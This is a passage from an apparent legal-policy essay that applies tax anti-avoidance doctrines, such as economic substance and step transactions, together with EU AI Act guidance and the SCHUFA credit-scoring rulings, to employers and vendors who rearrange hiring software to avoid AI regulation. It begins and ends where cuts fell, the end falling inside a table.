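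The judges left open whether avoidance counts as a purpose when it is only a means to a business end. In an earlier case, *Fisher*, a family had moved its telephone betting business to Gibraltar to escape British betting duty and argued that its only aim was to save the business. The Court of Appeal decided in 2021 that avoiding the duty and saving the business were inseparable, since hardly anyone avoids tax for its own sake. The Supreme Court later reversed the result on other grounds. In *Kleinwort Benson* (1968), by contrast, a judge had called it an abuse of language to say that a securities dealer buys a bond to get a tax advantage just because tax affects the price it can pay. Lord Justice Snowden found the two approaches hard to reconcile.

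The employer that gives its software less weight would rely on *Kleinwort Benson* and argue that the cost of an audit was one figure among many in an ordinary budget. A regulator would cite *Fisher* and answer that the employer saved money by escaping the audit, so it can't present the saving as a separate purpose.

### "Intended purpose" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also refers to purpose, but it means what a system is for, whereas a tax court asks why somebody made an arrangement. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider writes all of these, so it can try to leave the high-risk class by describing its product differently.

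In the general principles of its draft guidelines, the European Commission says providers should describe a system's intended use unambiguously. If a provider's materials present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes it.

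In rearrangement (a), the vendor renames its score an "insight" and forbids use in hiring, while the employer goes on sorting applicants by it. Whether this works depends on the rest of the vendor's behaviour:

- The vendor's website still shows a list of applicants ordered by "insight", next to praise from a head of recruitment. The exclusion fails and the system stays high-risk.
- The vendor now advertises a tool that evaluates any kind of document, and drops the exclusion because it puts customers off. Hiring is a foreseeable use of a tool that can evaluate CVs, so the system is high-risk again.
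- The vendor excludes hiring in every document, uses only examples about customer feedback, and turns recruiters away. Its system is then outside the high-risk class as far as hiring is concerned. The provider's duties then fall on any employer that ranks applicants with it anyway.

The vendor in the example used to sell its product for scoring applicants and still has employers as customers, so it would have to give up much of its business to get the third result. R, the cost of rearranging, is therefore far higher than the cost of rewriting a contract. The vendor's motive doesn't matter in any of these cases, so having a business reason for the new wording wouldn't help.

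A vendor could still remove every reference to hiring from what it publishes and quietly go on selling to employers. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), reads the draft as giving no protection where a system's described purpose doesn't match what it does in practice. The general principles support that reading most clearly when the vendor's own materials contradict each other. If the materials are consistent, the draft treats use outside them as misuse, and the authority would have to show from the vendor's conduct that hiring was the real purpose. A price per vacancy, a connection to recruiting software or a model trained on past hiring decisions would be good evidence. So would anything sales staff told customers, since the definition includes "statements".

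Because providers classify their own systems, an authority has to suspect the vendor before it looks for any of this evidence.

### An employer with two reasons

A law could also borrow the test used in tax law and disregard any change to a hiring procedure if leaving the law's scope was one of its main purposes. This test is hard to apply when an employer adds a human reviewer partly to improve its decisions and partly to avoid the law.

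Suppose the law applies only to decisions in which no person takes part, and complying would cost an employer $40,000 a year. The employer has recruiters read the 9,500 applications that nobody read before. This takes 475 hours and costs $19,000 at $40 an hour. The employer expects the better hires to be worth $15,000 to it. Without the law, the employer would lose $4,000 on the reading and wouldn't do it. With the law, the reading leaves the employer $36,000 better off than complying would.

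A test that considered only purpose would count against this employer. Escaping the law is worth more than twice as much to it as the better hires, so escape looks like the dominant purpose and is certainly a main one. In Canada, one sign that a transaction lacks economic substance is that the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected return from everything else. Here, escaping the law is worth $40,000 and everything else loses $4,000. Yet 9,500 more people now have their applications read by somebody with time to do it. If the city ignored the reviewers because of the employer's motive, the employer would stop paying them.

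The second condition in most of the tax tests deals with this. On the Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Burlington*, an employer that puts real people in charge is taking a benefit that the law offers for doing so. The British test would probably lead to the same result, because careful reading by people is neither contrived nor at odds with the policy of a law about decisions made without them. Part IVA has no separate second condition, so it would be a poor model for hiring laws.

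Mixed motives like these are probably normal, because the same laws that let deployers avoid some rules by involving humans also treat human involvement as a good thing. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk, as Freshfields points out. Employers also have their own reasons to add people, such as fear of discrimination claims or complaints from candidates.

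The people behind an arrangement may also have different purposes. The head of recruitment may want better hires, the lawyer may want to avoid an audit, and the vendor may have suggested the new procedure to all its customers as a way to stay outside the law. The treaty provision in *Burlington* covered the purposes of "any person concerned", which would include the vendor's. The British Act refers to the purpose of the arrangements, so nobody has to decide whose motive counts.

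Some evidence could separate the motives:

- Timing. An employer that added reviewers two weeks before the law took effect has more to explain than one that added them three years earlier. Timing is among the matters that Australian courts must consider.
- Offices elsewhere. If the employer hires for the same jobs in a state without such a law and uses no reviewers there, better decisions probably weren't the reason.
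- Measurement. An employer that wanted better hires would normally check whether it got them, for example by comparing the people whom reviewers rescued with those whom the software chose.
- What happens when the law changes. If legislators decide that reviewers no longer take a system outside the law, an employer that valued their judgment will keep them.

Emails and budget papers would also help, though legal privilege may protect the most revealing ones. The regulator can use this evidence only if it knows about the change, and a duty to report changes made to avoid the rules would do little to ensure that it does. Britain requires the disclosure of certain tax avoidance schemes, but according to Ross Martin's *Property incorporation schemes were not notifiable under DOTAS*, a tribunal held in 2026 that two schemes for moving property into companies fell outside that duty because a tax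 advantage was not their main purpose. An employer with a plausible business reason would likewise decide that it had nothing to report.

A rule that depended on purpose could miss systems arranged with good motives. Suppose a personnel manager who has never heard of the law sets up arrangement (b), with an assistant clicking through all 9,500 rejections, because she thinks candidates will find it reassuring. Her purpose is innocent under every test in the table, so the rule would not cover her employer, even though the software still chose everybody who was rejected.

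## Can the law look past form to what a system does?

The manager in the last example wanted to reassure candidates, so only a rule that ignores her reasons could cover her employer. A substance-over-form rule applies the law to what an arrangement does, whatever its maker calls it. Tax judges have argued about such rules since 1935, when the highest courts of the United States and Britain reached opposite results within four months.

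### Two judgments from 1935

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But American law did not tax shares that an owner received in a "reorganization", and the statute defined that term to include a transfer of assets to a new company under the same control.

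On 18 September 1928 she founded the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares and immediately sold them for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which would have been taxed much less than a dividend.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Gregory's steps followed the terms of the definition and that people may lawfully arrange to pay less tax. It put her motive aside and considered only whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". The Court read "reorganisation" to mean reorganising a business, and Averill had never done any business. Gregory therefore owed tax as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend.

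The British case concerned the Duke of Westminster's servants. The Duke could not deduct their wages when calculating his surtax, an extra tax on high incomes, but he could deduct yearly sums that he had bound himself by deed to pay. In August 1930 he signed a deed promising his gardener, Frank Allman, 38 shillings a week for seven years, whether or not Allman kept working for him. The Duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to accept only enough to bring the total up to his old pay. If his old wage was 60 shillings, as one of the judges supposed, he now got 38 under the deed and 22 in wages while doing the same work.

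In *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935), the tax authorities argued that the 38 shillings were in substance wages, but four of the five judges in the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Tomlin wanted to discard the "supposed doctrine" that a court may ignore the legal position and tax the substance. He said the substance of a deal was the set of rights and duties the parties had created, and Allman had a right to his 38 shillings even if he never worked again. Lord Atkin dissented, but on the ground that the letter was itself a contract under which the deed's payments counted towards Allman's wages.

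The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the Duke took on a real risk to get his deduction and Gregory took on none. The Duke's servants could now leave, work for someone else and go on collecting their weekly payments, which is why Lord Macmillan doubted that many employers would copy him. The rearrangements of the hiring system resemble Gregory's, because an employer gives up nothing by calling a score an "insight" or cutting its weight from 51 to 49.

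### Britain's way back to substance

The Duke of Westminster's case limited arguments based on substance in British tax law until the House of Lords decided *Ramsay* in 1981. A farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme to produce a loss. It made two matching loans, then moved the interest from one to the other, which made the second loan more valuable. It sold that loan at a profit, which it said was exempt, and claimed a deduction for an almost equal loss on some shares. Overall it had lost little more than the fees. The Lords considered the scheme as a whole and found no loss of the kind Parliament had in mind.

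In 1984 Lord Brightman turned this into a formula with two requirements, that the transactions form a planned series and that some steps have no purpose except avoiding tax. In *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), the Lords rejected these as "factual pre-requisites", because *Ramsay* was about how to interpret a statute. British courts now prefer the wording of a Hong Kong judge, Robert Ribeiro, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Altrad Services Ltd v HMRC* (2024). They ask whether the provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". Ribeiro added that courts will quite likely, but not always, disregard steps with no commercial purpose.

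Two rulings from 25 November 2004 show when courts look past form and when they don't. In *Scottish Provident*, a life insurer and a bank had exchanged options on government bonds to produce a tax loss. The options would normally have cancelled each other out, so the parties set one price at 90 to leave a small chance that only one side would use its option. Taxation (2004) reports that the Lords ignored that chance because it had no commercial justification and was part of the scheme.

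The taxpayer won the other case, the House of Lords' *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004). A finance company had bought a gas pipeline, leased it back to the seller and claimed a tax allowance for the cost. The tax authority objected that the money had gone round in a circle. But the allowance depended only on whether the finance company had spent money on equipment for its leasing trade, and it had. Similarly, both sides in *Mayes v HM Revenue & Customs* (2009) agreed that a court can't disregard a step merely because the taxpayer took it solely to avoid tax.

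A judge who read New York's rule about weights in this way could easily deal with arrangement (d), which pairs the score with a criterion that nearly every applicant meets. That criterion serves the same purpose as the price of 90. Without it, the employer relies on the score alone, and the rule applies.

The version with a recruiter is closer to the pipeline. Her ratings hardly varied, but they were a real criterion and counted for 60 percent, more than the score. The judge would have to decide whether "weighted" in the rule means the number in the formula or the effect on the ranking, and the Department may well have meant the number.

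### The American test

After *Gregory*, American courts developed what they call the economic substance doctrine. They usually considered whether a transaction had real effects apart from tax and whether the taxpayer had a business reason for it. Some courts required both, others were satisfied with either, and a few weighed a longer list of factors. In 2010 Congress settled that disagreement with section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction now has economic substance only if it meets both limbs of a test:

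- Economic position. The transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", leaving aside its federal income tax effects.
- Purpose. The taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" for it, again leaving those tax effects aside.

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court applied both. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies that he controlled. His other businesses bought policies from them and deducted the premiums from their taxable income. Small insurers can choose to pay tax only on their investment income, so his insurance companies received the premiums untaxed.

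To assess his economic position, the judges traced the payments. Between 2013 and 2016 his businesses paid his insurers just over $4.5 million in premiums. The insurers put 51 percent of their premiums into a pool with other such insurers and got much of it back within a year. Over the same years, his businesses kept buying ordinary insurance against many of the same risks, for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year.

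The judges read the emails to assess Patel's purpose. His assistant had asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning his insurance company, and the actuary changed premiums on request. An adviser wrote the business plan after Patel had decided to go ahead. Patel failed the purpose test as well as the economic position test, though failing on economic position alone would have been enough for him to lose.

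By contrast, the Supreme Court accepted the form of a deal in *Frank Lyon* (1978). A bank in Arkansas wanted a new headquarters, but regulators objected to its plan for financing and owning one. The Frank Lyon Company bought the building as it was built, leased it to the bank and claimed the tax deductions that go with ownership. The government argued that the bank was the real owner. The Court ruled for Lyon, which had put in $500,000 of its own money and was liable for a loan of more than $7 million from an independent lender. The Court stressed that business and regulatory realities had encouraged the deal, which was "not shaped solely by tax-avoidance features".

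The regulators' objection helped Lyon because it was a reason other than tax. In a substance rule for hiring software, the wish to escape regulation would replace the tax motive, and a court would have to exclude it when weighing the deployer's reasons.

### When the doctrine is "relevant"

Section 7701(o) applies only to transactions "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. But no court before 2010 had used the word "relevant" when deciding whether to apply the doctrine.

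In *Patel*, the Tax Court held unanimously that courts must decide, as a separate step, whether the doctrine is relevant before applying its two limbs. To decide this, the judges checked whether earlier courts had applied the doctrine to similar deals. They found that earlier courts had, including in a case about a company's own insurance subsidiary.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, took a broader view five months later in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Congress had changed the taxation of foreign profits in 2017, and Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, found a gap in the new rules. A US owner could receive certain dividends from a foreign company tax-free, because the profits behind them were generally expected to have been subject to US tax already. Selling a foreign company could count as receiving such a dividend, up to the amount of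 that company's recorded profits. But only someone who still owned the company on the last day of its tax year owed tax on the profits themselves.

In four days in December 2018, Liberty Global created $4.8 billion of profits on paper in a Belgian subsidiary, then sold its stake to its own British parent before the year ended. It claimed that its entire $2.4 billion gain was a tax-free dividend. The company had drafted the plan, called Project Soy, sixteen times. It admitted that the first three of the plan's four steps did not change its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax. It argued only that the economic substance doctrine wasn't relevant, because it had followed the tax code's rules and used only ordinary steps, such as choosing a legal form for a subsidiary.

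Two of the three judges held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. They disregarded the three steps, which left the gain taxable. They also refused to exempt a scheme merely because some of its parts were ordinary, since advisers would then add an ordinary part to every scheme.

Judge Allison Eid dissented. She read the older cases as applying the doctrine only where the tax provision itself used a word about economic reality, such as "loss", "indebtedness" or "reorganization". Other provisions are deliberately formal, and Congress wants taxpayers to be able to rely on them. She quoted an earlier case warning that the government otherwise "takes away with the executive hand what it gives with the legislative". In August the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026).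 Three judges dissented, arguing that the panel should have followed the approach in *Patel*.

The disagreement would affect how a similar doctrine worked in AI law. Under Eid's approach, a judge would look past the paperwork in Colorado, because "materially influence" is a phrase about effects, but would let a New York employer rely on its weight of 49, because "weighted more than any other criterion" refers to a number. Under the majority's approach, the judge would ask whether the city meant to exempt an employer whose ranking hadn't changed. Tax doctrine doesn't extend to hiring, so legislators would have to write one of these approaches into the law, and they could avoid the American dispute by specifying which one courts should follow.

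### The case against a standard, and Weisbach's reply

Critics of the economic substance doctrine say that nobody can tell in advance when it applies. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026) told the Tenth Circuit that the IRS, the US tax authority, had refused to set guidelines and chosen "regulation by litigation". Examiners have raised the doctrine more often, according to Crowell & Moring's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win*. EY's *Tax Court requires relevancy determination when applying economic substance doctrine* (2026) reports that a district court has applied it to transfer pricing, the prices that companies in one group charge each other.

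The courts are also inconsistent. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* (2026) argues that the *Liberty Global* ruling gives little guidance and is in tension with the Tax Court. The Tax Court follows the appeals court that would review the case, so the meaning of "relevant" can depend on where the taxpayer lives. A taxpayer who guesses wrong may owe a penalty of up to 40 percent even after acting in good faith. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) advises companies to plan for this risk.

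These complaints are more persuasive in general than in the decided cases. Patel and Liberty Global both lost, and neither could claim to have been surprised. Liberty Global's advisers had warned it that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) calls the company's steps farcical, and its own admissions make that hard to dispute. The uncertainty matters more for ordinary choices made for tax reasons, such as financing a company with debt instead of shares. The committee report accompanying section 7701(o) listed several such choices as normally safe, but the statute itself contains no exceptions.

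The best general defence of standards is the American law professor David Weisbach's argument, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), that avoidance can make rules more complicated than standards. A lawmaker writing a rule would like to ignore rare transactions, but if the rule produces a wrong but favourable result for one of them, taxpayers will seek it out until it is no longer rare. The lawmaker then has to add a patch, which has gaps of its own. A standard doesn't need these patches because a court can deal with the odd case when it arises. A short rule backed by an anti-avoidance standard can therefore be simpler than a rule meant to work alone.

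New York's rule about weights illustrates his point. To stop the tricks described so far with rules alone, the Department would need separate clauses for criteria that everybody meets, scores split in two, and human ratings that barely vary. Each clause would need definitions, which vendors would study for loopholes. With a backup standard, the Department could keep its three cases and add one sentence covering any arrangement that leaves the software's effect on the ranking essentially unchanged. Most employers would never need to think about that sentence.

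The 2010 committee report similarly justifies the American doctrine on the ground that a system made only of rules is "incapable of preventing all unintended consequences". But this defence depends on someone enforcing the standard. The IRS can examine a taxpayer's return and disallow a deduction, whereas an employer that classifies its own software would also decide whether the reserve sentence applied.

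### A substance test that lawyers beat

A test of substance is no protection if people can satisfy it piece by piece. American tax law used such a test until the end of 1996 to distinguish corporations from partnerships. The distinction matters because a corporation pays tax on its profits and its shareholders pay again on their dividends, while partners pay only once. The Treasury didn't rely on the name that state law gave a business. It looked at four features:

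- The business would survive the departure of an owner.
- Managers ran it on behalf of the owners.
- The owners were not personally liable for its debts.
- They could freely sell their shares in it.

A business with at least three of these features was a corporation. The Treasury had tilted the test against corporate status in 1960, after a group of Montana doctors won the right to be taxed as a corporation and so get favourable pensions. The tilt later helped investors who preferred partnerships because they could deduct the losses on their own tax returns.

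Their lawyers only had to remove two features. The agreement might provide that the business would dissolve if a particular partner went bankrupt, unless the others voted to continue, and that nobody could sell a share without a manager's consent. The investors still had professional managers and were still not personally liable for the business's debts. In 1988 the IRS accepted that a limited liability company, which protects every owner from that liability, could also be taxed as a partnership.

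By 1996 the Treasury conceded that a private business could generally be taxed as a partnership while being virtually indistinguishable from a corporation, though small firms might lack the expertise to arrange it. From 1 January 1997 it let most businesses choose their classification on a form, a system known as "check-the-box". This ended one kind of dispute but led to others. In Project Soy, a Belgian subsidiary that the tax rules had treated as part of its parent became a separate corporation for tax purposes by changing its legal form, which produced most of the project's paper profits.

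The old test failed because it counted features that a lawyer could easily change one at a time, and nobody measured how much each one mattered. California's definition of human involvement has the same weakness. An employer can show that its reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has authority by producing a training certificate, a CV on the same screen and a line in a job description, even if the reviewer never changes anything. The Treasury's solution wouldn't work here either. A business that ticked a box still owed tax in one form or another, but an employer that could choose whether a hiring law applied would choose not to be covered.

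### What the substance of a hiring system is

In tax, substance means what happened to the money and the risk. For software that affects decisions, the obvious counterpart is the difference it makes to outcomes. In the hiring example, that means whether different people would get interviews if the employer removed the score and changed nothing else.

Asking whether the outcome would change without the tool can mislead when the software is good at imitating people. Suppose a vendor trains the scoring tool on a recruiter's past choices until it picks exactly the 500 applicants she would have picked. Having her read every application instead would change no outcome, even though the software now makes the choice. If her past choices were biased, the software repeats the bias 10,000 times without anybody looking.

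How much human work the software replaces therefore also matters. At three minutes each, reading 10,000 applications takes 500 hours. With the tool, the recruiter reads 500 applications in 25 hours. Arrangement (b), in which an assistant approves each rejection in five seconds, brings the total to about 38 hours, still less than a tenth of the time needed to read every application. Replaced work counts only when it included judging people, because a calculator also replaces a great deal of work without deciding anything that matters.

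Software can also narrow the options a person sees. It may remove 95 percent of the applicants before the recruiter judges the top 500 independently, and an observer who watched only her would not see that influence. This effect is the easiest to prove because the employer's records will normally show how many applications anyone opened. A sorted list can have much the same effect if she stops reading after the first few pages.

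These effects suggest adapting section 7701(o) so that a court would disregard a change to the hiring system unless, apart from its legal consequences, it meaningfully altered how applicants are judged. All four rearrangements would fail this test, at least as the employer carries them out in the example. An employer would pass if its recruiters carefully read all 10,000 applications.

AI rules should leave out the purpose limb. The employer in the previous section had recruiters read every application but would not have paid for this without the law. It might well fail to show a substantial purpose apart from the law, even though its applicants got exactly what legislators would have wanted for them.

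### Comparing outcomes with and without the output

Influence is easiest to measure when a formula makes the decision. In perhaps an afternoon, an analyst can give every applicant the same score, rerun the formula and count how many decisions change. In arrangement (d), nearly everybody would tie, and the employer would have to choose 500 people by lot. On average, only 25 of the original 500 would be chosen again, so the software determined about 95 percent of the shortlist.

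Even here the employer could report a much smaller number. The lottery replaces 475 people on the shortlist with 475 others, so the result changes for 950 of the 10,000 applicants, or 9.5 percent, because most would have been rejected either way. If a law used "the share of decisions the software changed" as its test, a tool that controls the shortlist would look like a minor aid, so the law has to specify which share counts.

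A person's judgment can't be run again like a formula, so the employer needs an experiment. Say it hides the score for a random half of the 500 applications and shows it for the other half, and the recruiter picks 25 people from each. She interviews 10 percent of both groups, and a simple comparison would find no influence. The difference appears only when the analyst sorts the applications by score:

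| Share she interviews | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half | 12% | 18% |
| Lower-scoring half | 8% | 2% |
| All applications | 10% | 10% |

When the score is hidden, she favors higher-scoring applicants by 4 points, because her criteria partly overlap with the software's. When she can see the score, the gap grows to 16 points, so showing it to her adds 12 points.

With 500 applications, the test would miss an effect of this size more than a third of the time. The employer would need about 750 to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it. The recruiter has to read those applications anyway, so the main burdens are the analyst's time and whatever the employer loses by making half of its choices without the score. A landlord with twelve applicants for a flat has too few to run this test. A vendor could pool results from many customers, but the average wouldn't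 show which customers follow the software blindly.

The experiment covers only applications that reached the recruiter. The employer could learn about the other 9,500 by having her read a random sample without scores. Reading 400 would take 20 hours and cost $800 at $40 an hour. If she would have shortlisted 12 of them, the best estimate is that the software turned away 285 people she would have shortlisted, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 150 to 490.

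Each of these tests also requires deciding what "without the output" means. The alternative might be a recruiter who reads everything, one who glances at each CV for five seconds, or a keyword search. The software's measured influence depends on which one is used. If the employer may choose, it will pick the alternative closest to what the software already does. An employer's previous procedure can serve as the standard, but a new company may never have hired without software.

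Habit also distorts the results. A recruiter who has used the score for three years may have learned to prefer the kind of applicants it ranks highly, so hiding it for a month would understate its influence. An employer could also run the test on a vacancy where good applicants are easy to recognise, then apply the reassuring result to all its jobs.

### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

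Tax judges rarely face these problems, because they know what they are comparing. Without the Averill Corporation, Gregory would have received a dividend, and without the first three steps of Project Soy, Liberty Global would have had $2.4 billion of taxable gain. In each case the court could disregard the arrangement and find a sum that the law already taxed. The payments appeared in bank, buyer and accounting records, so nobody had to estimate them.

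When a court disregards a sham reviewer, it finds no such sum. It can order the employer to commission an audit and notify future applicants, but it can't determine which of the 9,500 would have got an interview, because nobody made the choice it would need for comparison.

Tax judges also have a clearer idea of what the legislature was protecting than judges applying AI laws would. Courts have spent generations working out what counts as income, and in *Liberty Global* the trial judge could explain in detail how Congress meant its provisions to fit together. Legislators have had only a few years to decide how much influence software should have before the law applies, and Colorado changed its answer within two years. In New York, a judge trying to determine the law's purpose would have to choose between the council's phrase, "substantially assist", and the Department's narrower list.

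The remaining difference is that influence is estimated with a margin of error, while a legal trigger has to give a yes or no. If a law covered any tool that turned away at least 300 people whom a recruiter would have shortlisted, the sample of 400 applications would not settle whether this tool was covered. The employer would cite the estimate of 285, and the regulator would answer that the true number might be 490.

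## What if the decision is split among systems, firms or steps?

An estimate of the software's influence also depends on what counts as the software. In arrangement (c), the employer splits its scorer among three vendors, which supply a skills tagger, a rater and a sorter. Each vendor can argue that its module decides nothing. Taxpayers split transactions into steps for much the same reason, and American courts sometimes treat the steps as one transaction.

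### Joining the steps

Under the step transaction doctrine, a court may tax a series of formally separate steps as one transaction. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax. The court may ignore those stops.

Judges use three tests to decide whether to join the steps:

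- Binding commitment. When the taxpayer took the first step, it already had an obligation to take the later ones.
- End result. The taxpayer intended from the outset to reach a particular result, and the steps were only the means.
- Interdependence. The steps depend on one another so closely that one would have been pointless without the rest.

Under the Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States of America* (1999), meeting one test is enough. The end result test depends only on whether the taxpayer intended the end result. Wanting to save tax doesn't count against the taxpayer.

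The tests can give different results, as they did in the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C.I.R.* (1982). In 1973 McDonald's bought out a group of franchisees it had fallen out with. The group wanted cash and McDonald's wanted to pay in its own shares, so they agreed on 361,235 shares that the group could sell in a public offering McDonald's planned for June. The share price then fell from $60 to $52, McDonald's postponed the offering, and the group sold nearly all its shares in October at more than $71.

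If sellers swap a business for shares and stay invested, American tax law treats the deal as a reorganisation, and the buyer must keep the old, lower book values of the assets. If they cash out, the buyer can value the assets at the price it paid and deduct more depreciation. McDonald's subsidiaries claimed the larger deductions, and $566,403 in tax was in dispute.

The Tax Court accepted that the group had firmly intended to sell as soon as it could. But no contract obliged it to, so the court treated the merger and the sale as separate, in line with the binding commitment test. The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision and joined the two steps. The end result test supports joining them, because the group had meant to end up with cash all along. The taxpayers had asked for the steps to be joined, so the doctrine can help taxpayers as well as the tax authority.

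Courts now seldom use the binding commitment test, which parties could easily avoid by leaving the promise out of the contract.

A business reason for each step doesn't defeat the doctrine either. The True family in Wyoming wanted more ranchland. A buyer can't deduct the cost of land over time, but it can deduct the cost of oil leases. So one of the family's oil companies bought the land and swapped it for leases held by another, whose owners passed the land on to the family ranch. The family showed that this let the parents, who had more cash, pay a larger share. The judges accepted that reason but still treated the steps as one transaction, because an oil company had no use for ranchland except to pass it on.

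The same family used two small companies to buy oil leases and assign them to its producing companies. The judges sent this dispute back for trial because buying and reselling leases was the small companies' ordinary business, and when they bought a lease, the family did not yet know which producing company would get it.

The wording of contracts can settle whether separate steps are treated as interdependent. In the Tenth Circuit's *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc., et al. v. U.S.* (1991), a grocery group wanted to deduct a loss of about $2.35 million on a subsidiary that owned supermarkets. The law allowed no deduction for liquidating the subsidiary, so the group merged it into a buyer's company and immediately bought back everything except one store. Under its terms, the merger agreement would end automatically if the buy-back agreement did. The judges found the steps interdependent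 largely because of that clause.

They declined to apply the end result test because an earlier court had read the tax provision as a set of exact conditions that owners could arrange to meet or miss. An employer in New York could make the same argument about the city's rule on weights.

### A score that counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which different companies carried out the steps leading to a loan refusal. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

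Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the CJEU had to settle where in the chain the decision took place. It held that a credit score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score met the "solely" condition because a computer calculates it without human help. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, a bank could have argued that its loan officer's involvement took the whole process outside the article.

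The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on this description. They took no evidence of their own on how lenders behave.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to OQ. The bank might have to, but couldn't, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. The judges called this a risk of circumventing Article 22. Their reading applies whatever the firm's motive, and nobody had shown that SCHUFA designed its business to avoid the article.

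An American tax court applying the step transaction doctrine merges the steps into one event. In this judgment, the Court of Justice instead kept two events and gave legal weight to the earlier one. That suits a chain of independent firms, where nobody planned the whole, but it makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do. If SCHUFA sends the same score to two lenders, one may refuse everybody below a cutoff, while the other's staff read payslips and often lend to people below it. The score then counts as a decision for the first lender but not for the second, and SCHUFA may not know how each lender uses it.

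### How courts and regulators have used the ruling

German courts split over this dependence on the customer. In May 2024, the regional court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough and prohibited SCHUFA from calculating and forwarding scores automatically, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Higher courts wanted proof that the score had determined the particular decision. The Nuremberg court held that a "mere possibility" of influence was not enough in OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). In OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), the judges added that the GDPR calls for weighing the interests in each case and doesn't ban scoring in general.

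The higher courts stayed closer to the European judgment, which is limited to circumstances like OQ's. But their reading partly reopens the gap in protection, because a rejected customer has to show how the lender used the score, and the lender holds that evidence.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four such cases, and a court in Dresden must now rehear them (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Under the ruling, a person can demand details of the calculation if the company based its contract decision decisively on the score (Nicolas, *SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026). SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but the court strengthened consumers' position on proof (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026).

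The ruling got little attention, partly because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), thinks the lack of attention is a mistake and that the court has set a dangerous course.

Austrian authorities have acted directly against a credit agency. In September 2025 the data protection authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's score for automated decisions without that person's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The order covers only that person and, like the German rulings, still depends on what the recipient does with the score. A month earlier, Austria's Federal Administrative Court had held that the same agency must explain the scoring procedures it actually applied, PPC Land's *German court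 says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. That article mainly covers a Wiesbaden ruling that requires similar explanations of SCHUFA's scores.

### The draft rule on split architectures

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act more directly address systems split into parts that each look too minor to regulate. Under the draft, several AI systems that form part of a larger one count as a single system if their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", or if their combined intended purpose has that effect. The Commission says this is to prevent circumvention "by system design".

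The rule also overrides the filter that exempts listed systems performing only minor tasks. A module that performs only a narrow procedural task is still high-risk if it belongs to a larger system of this kind.

Procedural or preparatory parts stay eligible for the filter only if they are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The United States Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* shows what separable steps can look like. Landowners had sold three parcels to a conservation group for less than their value and claimed deductions for the gift. The tax authority argued that the three transfers were interdependent. The court disagreed because the group could have exercised each of its options alone, depending on how much money Congress provided.

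The draft's second condition is stricter than anything in that case. Suppose the employer's recruiters also use the tagger's output every day to search old applications. The tagger then has a use of its own, but it doesn't qualify because its tags still feed the rating.

### Arrangement (c) under each test

The table applies the tests to the employer's three modules, assuming the employer signed a separate contract with each vendor and can cancel any of them.

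| Test | What would join the modules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | An obligation, when the employer bought the tagger, to use the rater and the sorter as well | Separate |
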